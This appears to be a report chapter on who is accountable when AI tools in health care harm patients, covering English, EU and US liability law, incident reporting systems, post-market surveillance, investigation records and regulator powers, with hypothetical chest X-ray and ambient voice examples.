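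A doctor decides whether to follow the AI Clinician's advice, and so meets both conditions for that choice. But the doctor cannot change how the software reaches its advice and may not be able to find out why it gave it. The developers also have limited control, because they cannot specify everything a good clinician would take into account. For example, some of the fluid a patient loses never appears in the electronic record, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. Habli and colleagues concluded that nobody fully meets the traditional conditions for the system's decisions, and that judgements of accountability should include developers and safety engineers as well as clinicians.

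The same two conditions can be applied to the X-ray network. Suppose the tool fails to flag a cancer at Hospital A, a radiologist reports the image as clear, and the patient is diagnosed six months late.

| Who | Control | Knowledge | What would justify blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Can disagree with the tool, but cannot change it or shorten her list | Sees the image, but not why the tool passed it | She had stopped looking properly at images without a flag |
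| Hospital | Chooses the tool, the staffing and the training | Could test the tool on its own patients | It never tested the tool, or ignored poor results |
| Manufacturer | Designs and updates the tool | Knows the test results, but may hear little about daily use | It knew of a weakness and did not warn hospitals |
| Platform company | Delivers images and results | Knows which images arrived late or damaged | It did not tell hospitals about damaged images |
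| National funder | Sets conditions and deadlines | Sees how many X-rays the tool has processed, but not which cancers it missed | It set a deadline that left no time for testing |

Habli and colleagues are right that no party in the table controlled or fully understood the calculation that cleared this image. But each party controlled an earlier step and could have found out more than it did. A hospital that never tested the tool can hardly excuse itself by saying it did not know the tool performed badly on images from its oldest machine. Investigators can make much of the problem of many hands manageable by asking what each party should have checked. The problem remains unsolved when everyone took reasonable care and the tool still missed the cancer.

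The radiologist is in the most awkward position. Habli and colleagues point out that clinicians who form their own opinion of every case gain little from the AI, while those who accept its advice blindly have even less control over the decision and even less understanding of it.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Madeleine Elish, one of the researchers who studied Sepsis Watch at Duke, coined the term "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

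After an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not blameless, but Uber's decisions about braking and staffing had also contributed to the crash. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

A liability sink is a person or body held legally liable for a failure that others mostly caused. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) applies the term to doctors. Doctors may face a negligence claim if they reject correct advice from an AI, and they are the obvious people to sue if they follow wrong advice. The Society fears that English law could hold a doctor wholly liable for a mistake that began in the software.

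The Society gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a general practitioner follows an AI recommendation to raise a woman's dose of warfarin, and a week later she has a serious bleed. In the other, an AI tool finds nothing on a man's chest X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality. Six months later the man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones. The Society argues that the developer should share liability in both cases. But in its account of the second case, a later review of the original X-ray showed an abnormality that should have prompted further tests. The radiologist may therefore have been at fault too, and it would be fairer to say that the blame was shared than that the doctor was blamed for somebody else's error.

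The Medical Protection Society has an interest in who is held accountable because it represents more than 300,000 doctors, dentists and other health professionals and helps them with negligence claims. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Society acknowledges that it may take years for the number and type of AI claims to become clear.

Doctors in England also rarely pay damages for NHS work. An NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence, and NHS Resolution, the public body that handles claims against the service, pays through a scheme that the trusts fund. A similar state-backed scheme has covered the NHS work of general practices since 2019. If there is a liability sink in NHS care, it is mainly the NHS. The Society likewise says that taxpayers ultimately pay for NHS claims. Doctors in private practice are more exposed because they have to arrange their own cover.

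A doctor whose employer pays the damages may still face a complaint, a disciplinary hearing or an investigation by the General Medical Council, which can end a medical career. The Society gives no figures for how often AI has led to any of these. There is good evidence that doctors fear becoming liability sinks, but not yet that this has happened. This may change, since claims take years to arrive.

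*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which participants held hospitals more responsible for an adverse event that involved AI than for one that involved only a human physician. Participants also said they would be more likely to complain and take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

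What people say in a study may not match what they do after a real injury. In the survey *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, 988 people reported harm from NHS care or from a lack of access to it, of whom 17.0% had made a formal complaint and only 2.1% a legal claim. But if the two studies are right, hospitals can protect their reputation by having a doctor work with the AI, even if the doctor has no time to catch its mistakes. This could make the doctor a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over, although the findings about hospitals do not show that the blame moves to the doctor.

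### The law in England

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. The best guide to how they might rule is a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice. The Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

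The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that existing law can deal with most harms from AI. In negligence, a patient has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her injury as a result. A doctor's conduct is usually reasonable in law if a responsible body of medical opinion would support it and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains how this test might apply to AI. Doctors risk being found negligent if they use a tool they do not understand or fail to check its output properly. They might also be negligent for not using AI, and the Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an effective tool for finding tumours.

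A hospital cannot escape liability by blaming its supplier. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from another company. The trust has taken on responsibility for diagnosing its patients, so it remains liable if a defect in the tool harms one of them. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty because the trust keeps it even when it delegates the work. Mishcon de Reya interprets the Taskforce's statement to mean that a hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

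Clyde & Co describes a harder case, in which a clinician reasonably relies on a tool that turns out to be wrong. The defendant will argue that there was no breach of duty and that the claim should fail. If the developer was careless, the trust would still have to answer for that carelessness. But even a well-made X-ray tool will miss some cancers when nobody has been careless. It seems unsettled whether a trust has to compensate those patients, and there could be many of them if every trust uses such a tool.

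The patient may also be able to sue the developer. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce suggests that the developer of a tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. By contrast, companies that make general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms further down the supply chain that they could not have foreseen (Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*).

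Causation is often the greatest obstacle to a claim for delayed diagnosis. The patient generally has to prove that proper care by the defendant would probably have prevented the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost his claim for the reduced chance because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. An AI tool that delayed many such diagnoses could cause several deaths without anyone being able to prove that it caused a particular one.

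Courts have some ways to make proof easier for patients. If a developer should have kept a record of the data its tool used and did not, a judge may view the patient's evidence more generously. The Taskforce also sees no reason in principle why the rule of "material contribution to damage" should not apply to AI. This rule can help a patient when breaches of duty by several parties together caused one injury, even if she cannot show that any single breach was decisive. It could apply, for example, if a radiologist hardly looked at an image, the hospital had never tested the tool, and the manufacturer had concealed a weakness in it.

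The rule would probably not help the patient at Hospital F whose CT scan is delayed by the shared queue, because it may be that no one has breached a duty to her.

Patients harmed by a defective product can also claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The Act was written for physical goods, and it is uncertain how far it covers software. The Medical Protection Society says it does not cover software. Clyde & Co is more cautious, and thinks that AI built into X-ray equipment might be covered but a chatbot probably would not be. On this view, if two hospitals used the same model to read X-rays but only one bought it as part of a machine, only that hospital's patients might be able to claim under the Act.

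The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposes to change this. Its *Product liability* page sets out provisional proposals to count software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them. The proposals would also let courts presume a defect when the evidence is exceptionally difficult, unless the producer proved otherwise. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to act, so the law is unlikely to change soon.

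A trust that has compensated a patient can try to recover the money from the developer, either under their contract or under a 1978 Act that lets one wrongdoer claim a contribution from another. The contract may make this difficult, because AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform, according to the Medical Protection Society, cited in the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026). For a patient, suing the supplier can be slow and expensive. Capsticks' *AI Arriving?* notes that she may have to choose whom to sue from among the data providers, developers and installers, as well as the doctor and the hospital, and pay experts to explain how the AI reached its decision.

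### The European Union and the United States

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI supplied without hardware. The Medical Protection Society summarises the other main changes. A company can be liable for an unsafe update or for the way its system changes as it continues to learn. Importers, and in some circumstances online marketplaces, can be liable as well as manufacturers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product can also be liable, which could include a hospital that retrains a model itself. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if this is at least probable and technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove.

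Under the new rules, companies cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person. They can still agree with a hospital which of them ultimately pays, so the ban protects patients better than it protects hospitals.

The Directive covers only products placed on the market after the deadline (Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*), so many AI tools now in hospitals will remain under the old rules. National law still determines when a doctor or hospital is negligent. The EU proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but dropped it.

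The new Directive is expected to apply in Northern Ireland, where EU product liability law still applies after Brexit. A patient in Belfast could then sue the maker of an AI tool without proving fault, while a patient in Liverpool injured by the same tool might have to prove negligence.

In the United States, malpractice falls mainly under state law, and courts ask whether a doctor met the profession's standard of care. Hospitals are liable for their employees, but many doctors who work in them are not employees, so a hospital may dispute its responsibility for them. Claims against software developers are uncertain because courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, though some recent decisions have done so.

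Federal approval can also protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, based on their similarity to an existing device, and their manufacturers have much less protection from such claims.

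Contracts can move the cost back to the hospital. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in American health software contracts that left suppliers with almost no liability, even when their products had contributed to harm. If a hospital has also promised to cover its supplier's legal costs, it may have to pay when a patient successfully sues the supplier. Large hospital companies may be able to negotiate better terms than small rural hospitals, which have less bargaining power.

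### Five ways to allocate the cost

Many people in the UK are dissatisfied with the present law. The MHRA (2026) summarised 761 responses to a call for evidence by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its final recommendations later that year. Among patients and the public, 75% thought existing liability law was unfit for AI, as did 50% of health professionals and 49% of healthcare providers. In industry, 62% thought the law worked in most cases but had gaps, and 14% thought it was sufficient. People chose whether to respond, and the call closed five months before the Taskforce published its final statement, so these figures show how uncertain interested people felt rather than how well the law works.

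Respondents disagreed about who should be liable when AI contributes to harm. Some would hold the professional liable, others the healthcare provider or the manufacturer. But there was strong agreement that accountability should not rest with one person or institution, and many wanted to divide liability among everyone involved.

Sharing liability can weaken each party's reason to prevent harm, even if it seems fair. Suppose a fault will lead to £1 million in damages, and only the platform company can prevent it, for £300,000. If the company expects to pay all the damages, it will save money by preventing the fault. If five parties share the damages equally, the company pays only £200,000, so leaving the fault alone is cheaper. A fair division would have to match each party's power to prevent the harm, which may be hard to establish.

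Five possible arrangements create different incentives:

| Arrangement | Who gains a reason to prevent harm | Who can escape |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician is answerable as final decision-maker | The clinician, who will check more carefully or avoid the tool | The manufacturer, and managers who set the workload |
| The manufacturer is strictly liable for defects | The manufacturer, through design, testing and updates | A hospital that uses a sound product badly |
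| The hospital is liable for all negligent harm in its care (enterprise liability) | The hospital, through purchasing, staffing and training | The manufacturer, unless the hospital can recover the cost |
| A public fund compensates patients without proof of fault | Whoever pays into the fund, if payments depend on safety | Nearly everyone, if payments do not |
| The parties divide responsibilities by contract | Whoever accepted each task and its cost | The party with the most bargaining power |

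One advantage of making the clinician answerable is that an identifiable person always made the decision. It also suits the many respondents who want to keep a human in charge. But it gives clinicians a reason to protect themselves as well as their patients. A radiologist who fears being sued for ignoring a flag might request a CT scan for every flag, including those she thinks are false alarms. She would be safer from a claim, but patients at all seven hospitals would wait longer.

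The Medical Protection Society favours strict liability for AI manufacturers because they control product design. It says that matching liability to control has raised standards in aviation and pharmaceuticals. This is a good argument for faults that a manufacturer can correct centrally. Suppose radiologists keep overlooking the message "not analysed". The manufacturer could redesign the screen once for £200,000, whereas 100 hospitals might each spend £10,000 a year searching for missed images, a total of £1 million a year. The argument is weaker if the fault lies in one hospital's ageing X-ray machine, which the AI manufacturer cannot replace.

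Strict liability also depends on what counts as a defect. If a manufacturer discloses that its tool misses 10% of lung cancers, and the tool performs as disclosed, a patient whose cancer it missed may struggle to show that the tool is defective. Manufacturers would probably pass some of their insurance costs on to hospitals through higher prices, and small companies might leave the market.

Enterprise liability means the patient doesn't have to work out which of many people was at fault. It also puts pressure on the organisation that can test the tool locally, hire enough staff and stop using it. NHS trusts are already close to enterprise liability because they are legally responsible for their employees and have non-delegable duties. However, a trust's scheme payments may not be visibly linked to one department's choice of software, so the pressure may not reach the people who made that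 choice.

New Zealand has had a national no-fault scheme since 1974. People injured by medical treatment can receive compensation without proving negligence, but they generally cannot sue for damages. A separate commissioner handles complaints about poor care, so a patient can seek an explanation without her income depending on the outcome. A scheme like this could help patients when a carefully made tool misses their cancer. But it might not help the patient at Hospital F, because New Zealand's law excludes injuries caused solely by resource allocation decisions.

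Contracts can be more precise than any of these rules. A hospital and a supplier could agree that the supplier pays if an update reduces accuracy, and that the hospital pays if staff ignore its warnings. But a claim may arrive years later, and the promise to pay is worth little if the supplier is a start-up that has since gone out of business without insurance. Hospital F could not enforce the contract because it did not sign it.

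The most promising arrangement for NHS hospitals is probably for the hospital to pay the patient and then have a right, which no contract could remove, to recover the cost of a product defect from the manufacturer. The patient would have one organisation to claim against, and both the hospital and the manufacturer would have reason to take care. This still would not address the CT queue, because some organisation would also need to be answerable for waiting times across the whole region and have the power to reduce them.

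### Does blaming the system let people off?

When an explanation of patient harm involves many organisations, each of them can use it as an excuse. If a hospital's board attributes every injury to "the system", its members may never have to defend their own decisions.

The Thirlwall Inquiry, which reported in 2026, has made this objection harder to dismiss. It examined how the Countess of Chester Hospital responded to concerns about Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted in 2023 of murdering seven babies. According to Mondaq's *Reflections on the Thirlwall Inquiry, accountability, and patient safety*, clinicians repeatedly raised concerns, but senior leaders delayed and often put the hospital's reputation before protecting patients. The Inquiry raised the concern that parts of the NHS had become so anxious to avoid blame that they were reluctant to hold individuals properly accountable, though it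 did not call for a return to punishment.

The criticism is aimed at one understanding of "just culture", the idea that an organisation should respond fairly to mistakes so that staff feel able to report them. This idea shaped the NHS's current approach to investigating incidents, which replaced one that often attributed them to errors by front-line staff. Supporters of just culture reply that it was never meant to remove accountability. According to Mondaq, they hold that honest human error should not normally lead to punishment, but that risky or reckless behaviour and failures of leadership may. People who fear punishment for honest mistakes hide them, so nobody learns of the danger.

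The reply explains convincingly what just culture means, but it does not show that hospitals apply it properly. Professional regulators have long been able to stop doctors and nurses from practising, but the position of NHS managers has been less clear. The government plans to make senior managers more accountable, including by introducing ways to bar those who fail in their responsibilities. Until such measures take effect, a hospital that avoids blaming its nurses may in practice leave nobody accountable.

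The Letby case's lesson about leaders who do not act on warnings applies directly to AI, although the case is an imperfect guide because it concerned suspected deliberate harm by one person. Suppose a tired radiologist at Hospital A overlooks one faint shadow that the tool has also missed. This is an honest error, and punishing her would probably make her colleagues less willing to report theirs. If she regularly signs reports without opening the images, she is risking patients' lives, though an investigator should ask whether her list was too long for anyone to read properly. If the board has kept using the tool to meet a national target after receiving three reports that it performs badly on images from one machine, board members should have to explain their decision to someone who can remove them.

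Blaming an individual can also protect an organisation. For example, calling the false diagnosis in the Annie case a human error drew attention away from the software that produced it. An investigator should therefore be equally suspicious of a board that blames only the system and a supplier that blames only the user.

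## How are harms from a shared AI product detected and investigated?

A failure has to be noticed before anyone can be held accountable for it. Hospitals, suppliers and regulators each hold only part of the evidence needed to explain why a shared AI product injured patients.

### Why one hospital may see no pattern

In a hypothetical example, an AI product harms one patient in every 10,000 uses, and each hospital uses it 5,000 times a year. Each hospital would average 0.5 cases a year. Its chance of seeing none in a given year is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. It has a 30% chance of seeing one case, which proves little, and only a 9% chance of seeing two or more.

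A hospital that uses the product 5,000 times in a year without seeing harm has only weak evidence that it is safe. The hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 6 in 10,000 uses. If the actual rate is 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 uses, or six years, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

A hundred such hospitals can expect 50 cases a year between them. If staff report one case in ten, they will send about five reports, probably from five different hospitals. Someone who received all five could recognise a common fault, but only if the reports named the product.

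The reports would also need to name the version. Suppose the fault exists in only one version, which the supplier replaces after three months. The hospitals could then expect 12 or 13 cases and one or two reports, and the chance of two or more reports would be about 36%. An investigator who tested the current version would not find the fault.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the hospital learns of the harm. If an AI-drafted letter from a hospital clinic gives the wrong dose of a drug, the patient may fall ill at home and see a general practitioner who does not know that AI drafted it.

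### Where people can report harm

England has two main national reporting routes, the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme and NHS England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service. In the United States, reports about devices go to the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

| Route | Who reports | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Card | Health professionals, patients and the public | Suspected problems with medicines and medical devices | Faults in software that users do not think of as a device |
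| Learn from Patient Safety Events | Mainly NHS staff | What happened to a patient, whatever the cause | The product and version, if the reporter does not know that AI was involved |
| MAUDE | Manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report; clinicians and patients may | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | Errors that appear only across many patients |

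A doctor who finds a false diagnosis in an AI-drafted note could report it through either English route. If she records it in the NHS service as a documentation error without mentioning the software, anyone searching for faults in that product is unlikely to find her report.

HSJ (2026), a publication for NHS managers, found that the Yellow Card scheme had received only five reports about ambient voice technology in the 12 months to the beginning of May. They concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts told HSJ they would have expected more, because general practices already use these products widely and hospitals are running what they call pilots. HSJ also searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 suppliers on NHS England's register and found only three. The MHRA said people could have reported problems with the others on a separate form, and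 it added the missing 20 after HSJ asked about them.

The legal status of these products may also discourage reports. According to Stanciuc, 27 ambient voice products are in use and none is regulated as a medical device, so a doctor could reasonably think that a reporting scheme for devices does not cover them. Even for products that are devices, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* suggests that some health professionals do not know the Yellow Card scheme applies to AI. Professionals also blamed their workload for the under-reporting of safety incidents in general. Several respondents wanted a national reporting system for AI incidents. That could bring the five reports in the example together, but a doctor would still have to notice the error and find time to report it.

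MAUDE holds many more reports, but they are hard to use. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to FDA-cleared AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them (63%). Their manufacturers may report more diligently, and MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so these counts do not establish that the two products are the most dangerous.

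None of the 943 reports gave the event's location, 32% omitted its date, and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% omitted the date and 13% omitted the occupation. Without the location, an analyst cannot tell whether five reports describe one hospital's problem or a fault in five hospitals. A missing date makes it harder to work out which version of the software was in use.

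The categories can also mislead. Only two reports were filed as deaths, and neither indicated that the device, a glucose monitor, was to blame. A company that analyses heart scans filed a missed diagnosis as an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. In two other reports, a monitoring platform failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. These counted only as malfunctions because no patient was seriously harmed, although a repeat could be fatal.

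Babic and colleagues describe another problem, which better form-filling would not solve. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The predictions are clearly wrong for the group as a whole, but a doctor who sees one of the healthy patients has no malfunction to report, because an 80% chance of disease still allows for a patient being healthy.

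Recalls are another possible sign of trouble. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Half of these recalls came more than 458 days after approval. The researchers also searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, but found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. There may have been no public reports, or the search may have missed them because it relied on the names of manufacturers and devices. Either way, someone relying on the same search would have found no warning about those 22 devices.

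*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for other devices that went through the same regulatory route. The lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer or that their errors are harder to notice.

### Monitoring without waiting for a report

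A hospital or manufacturer can also check a product's performance without waiting for a complaint. This is part of post-market surveillance, the collection and review of safety and performance data after a product is in use. In the hypothetical chest X-ray network, surveillance could draw on four kinds of data.

| Data | What a change might mean | Who holds the data | When they are available |
|---|---|---|---|
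| Inputs, such as images | A new X-ray machine, different patients, or images that never arrived | Hospital and platform company | Same day |
| Outputs, such as flags | An update has made the tool more or less cautious | Hospital, platform company and perhaps the manufacturer | Same day |
| Overrides, when a radiologist rejects the tool's result | The tool is getting worse, or radiologists trust it less | Hospital | Within days |
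| Outcomes, such as confirmed cancers | The tool is missing more cancers or causing more unnecessary scans | Cancer clinic, general practices, other hospitals and cancer registries | Weeks to years |

Data on an AI tool's inputs and outputs is available quickly but cannot show whether patients are better or worse off. For example, if the share of X-rays that the tool flags falls from 4% to 3%, the tool may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more cancers.

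Override rates are difficult to interpret because overriding an AI tool takes effort. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a clinician who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, although an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the clinician has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that the tool is accurate. A hospital could investigate by asking a second clinician to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's results.

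Patient outcomes are the best evidence of how well a tool works, but its misses show up later than its successes. Suppose 25 patients have a cancer that is visible on an X-ray in March, and the tool flags 20 of them. By the end of April, CT scans have confirmed those 20 cancers, and nobody knows about the other five, so the tool's detection rate in the hospital's figures is 100%. The rate falls to its true value of 80% only when the other five patients seek care for symptoms, perhaps a year later and perhaps at a different hospital.

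A stable average can also hide harm at one site. Suppose Hospitals A to E each see 100 patients with lung cancer in a year, and the tool flags 90 at each, or 450 out of 500. An update then raises this to 95 at Hospitals A to D but lowers it to 70 at Hospital E, which has an older X-ray machine. The total is still 450, but the tool now misses 30 cancers at Hospital E instead of 10.

Harm to a small group of patients is even easier to overlook. If 20 of a hospital's 200 cancer patients belong to an ethnic minority, and the tool finds 12 of their cancers instead of 18, its overall detection rate falls only from 90% to 87%, which could easily be due to chance. Across a hundred such hospitals, the number of cancers found in this group would fall from 1,800 to 1,200, a drop too large to be due to chance. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that the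 law should not let overall gains mask systematic harm to minorities. To detect such harm, somebody has to pool data from many hospitals, and the hospitals have to record each patient's group.

It is often unclear who would pool data from different hospitals. A manufacturer may see its product's outputs at every hospital but few of the outcomes, while each hospital sees only some outcomes for its own patients. *Patient Safety in the Era of AI* (2026), a commentary for the US National Academy of Medicine, points out that hospitals already use AI to detect adverse events, but mostly within single health systems. It proposes a standard national measurement system that could find patterns across them. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report to the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed a device's training data or if the conditions of its use have changed.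 In the UK, according to HTN, the National Commission recommended more regular performance reports, a way for manufacturers to report that a device is getting worse, and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

### Investigating a missed cancer

Carl Macrae has identified four challenges in managing the safety of AI in health care: detection, information sharing, explanation, and accountability with improvement. His *Systemic AI Safety* (2026) turns them into questions that hospitals and national bodies can use to check whether they are ready. The questions accompany his article on what would happen if AI killed a patient.

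An invented case illustrates each challenge. In March, the X-ray tool finds nothing on a patient's image at Hospital A, and the radiologist agrees. In September, the cancer clinic finds that the patient has advanced lung cancer. The manufacturer has updated the tool three times since March.

Detection is difficult because patients with advanced lung cancer are common and the X-ray report may not mention the AI tool, so the clinic has no particular reason to consider it. Hospital A could look for cancers the tool may have missed by checking, for every new lung cancer patient, whether the tool had cleared an X-ray in the previous year. A radiologist would then have to review those X-rays, since some cancers would not have been visible at the time. Macrae asks who would coordinate this monitoring and who would decide when the results are worrying enough to act on.

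Once Hospital A suspects the tool, it needs information from other organisations. The hospital has the image and the radiologist's report, but the platform company has the record of what it delivered, and the manufacturer knows what each update changed. The manufacturer may also know about similar complaints from hospitals in other regions. The manufacturer might withhold this information to protect commercial secrets or because it fears a lawsuit, and the hospital might hesitate to share a patient's image. Macrae asks what agreements will guarantee access. Hospital A can best obtain that guarantee before it signs the contract, when the supplier still wants the sale.

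To try to explain the error, the investigators could then run the March image through the version in use in March and the one before it. If only the older version flags the image, the update is probably at fault. If the March version flags the hospital's original image but not the copy the platform delivered, the platform is probably at fault. If every version misses the cancer, the shadow may be too faint for the tool to detect.

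They also have to explain why the radiologist agreed. Colleagues who know that the patient has cancer will find the shadow more easily than she could have. A fairer test is to mix the image with 50 ordinary ones and ask several radiologists to read them all. The investigators should also find out how many images she had to read that day, what she had been taught about the tool, and whether anyone had already complained about it.

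Running the software again works less well for products based on language models, which can produce different text from the same recording. Suppose an ambient voice product leaves a patient's allergy out of one in 50 drafts. If investigators ran the recording through the product ten times, there would be an 82% chance that every draft included the allergy. They could wrongly conclude that the doctor deleted it, unless someone had kept the original draft.

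The last challenge is to decide who must change what, and to make sure they do. If the March version caused the error, every hospital that used it would have to find the patients whose X-rays it wrongly cleared and check their images again, because correcting the current version would not help those patients. Macrae asks who will share the findings across the health system and who will ensure that organisations act on them. These tasks are separate from deciding who pays compensation and should not wait for a court case. They may depend on whether anyone has the power to withdraw the product.

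### The records that investigators need

An investigation like this is possible only if the organisations have kept the right records. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) advises health care providers to make sure that, months or even years after an event, they can reconstruct the part an AI tool played in it. The provider may have to identify the product, its version and any influence it had on later decisions, not just the type of tool.

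For the X-ray tool or an ambient voice product, a reasonably complete set of records would include:

- the product, version, settings and alert threshold in use at the time;
- the image or recording that the software received;
- the original output, before anyone edited it;
- who reviewed the output, when, and what they changed;
- the final record and the organisations that received it;
- the hazard log, safety case, risk assessments and training materials;
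- monitoring results and earlier complaints about the product.

The first five items help investigators find out what happened, and the others help them judge what the hospital knew about the risks. In the Annie case, a log of edits could have shown whether the staff member really corrected the false summary before saving the wrong version. The documents Annie received could have helped explain why it invented a hospital.

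A recording of a consultation is highly sensitive, and patients may prefer the hospital to delete it as soon as the doctor has approved the note. As a compromise, the hospital could keep the original draft and the log of edits for as long as the medical record, but delete most recordings after a few weeks unless someone has raised a concern. Investigators would then lose the recordings for errors discovered later. Berz notes that missing records can also count against an organisation in court.

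### The national investigation of ambient voice technology

NHS trusts carry out most patient safety investigations themselves, under a national framework for examining the whole system of care. Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift* reports that staff like the approach but need more resources and support to apply it consistently. Local teams may also struggle to investigate a supplier or another organisation. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's national patient safety investigator, can look beyond a single organisation.

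HSSIB launched an investigation of ambient voice technology in hospitals on 6 August 2026, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). It did so because hospitals are adopting the technology faster, its effects on safety are not fully understood, and national work has focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients, according to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*. HSSIB also found signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that new risks are being identified.

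The investigators will examine how the technology has harmed or might harm patients, its other safety risks, and how people understand accountability for it locally and nationally. They will use a framework for analysing AI systems in general. They have not yet published any findings, and HSSIB expects to publish the report in summer 2027.

The investigation concentrates on acute hospital care for adults, which makes it more manageable. But general practices already use ambient voice products widely. They also receive letters that hospitals draft with these products, so an error that starts in a hospital may cause harm outside the investigation's main setting. HSSIB has some experience of following problems across organisations from a pilot investigation of regional care pathways, which was not about AI. It found that accountability and responsibility can become misaligned, which leaves gaps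 in safety oversight (Clinical Services Journal's *HSSIB flags patient safety risks across regional care pathways*).

Some people fear that England will lose its capacity for system-wide safety investigation just as hospitals adopt more AI. James Titcombe, chief executive of Patient Safety Watch, cites a paper in which Macrae argues that health care may lose this capacity when it needs it most. Titcombe says aviation and rail already treat independent investigators as essential to safety.

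No coroner or national investigator appears to have published a full inquiry into a death linked to a health service's use of AI. Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths with violent, unnatural or unknown causes, and can issue a report if they think action could prevent future deaths. Weightmans expects reports that raise concerns about AI to "start appearing", which implies that it knows of none so far. Such deaths may have occurred without anyone recognising the link to AI. A coroner who reads a patient's notes may have no way of knowing that software drafted them unless the hospital recorded this and someone mentions it.

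## Who has the authority to oversee AI across a health system?

Once investigators know that an update to the chest X-ray tool caused missed cancers, somebody has to make the manufacturer correct it and make the hospitals recheck old images. In every country, different bodies hold these powers. Some actions that would protect patients at several hospitals are beyond the power of any single body.

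### Who can do what in England

The MHRA regulates devices, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects hospitals and other care providers, and the Information Commission enforces data protection law. The Information Commission took over from the Information Commissioner on 30 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

| Power | Who holds it | Where it stops |
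|---|---|---|
| Let a product onto the market | MHRA, with approved private bodies that assess higher-risk devices | Software that is not a medical device |
| Buy it | Trusts, general practices and sometimes national programmes | Each buyer's own services |
| Inspect a hospital that uses it | CQC | CQC judges the care and does not certify the software |
| Take it off the market | MHRA | Software that is not a medical device |
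| Restrict or close a service | CQC | One provider at a time |
| Order NHS providers to act on a danger | NHS England, the MHRA and a few others, through national patient safety alerts | Dangers that somebody has already recognised |
| Compel information | MHRA, CQC, the Information Commission and HSSIB, the national safety investigator | Each body's own purposes |
| Fine an organisation | Mainly the Information Commission, for misuse of personal data | Inaccurate AI that breaks no data protection rule |
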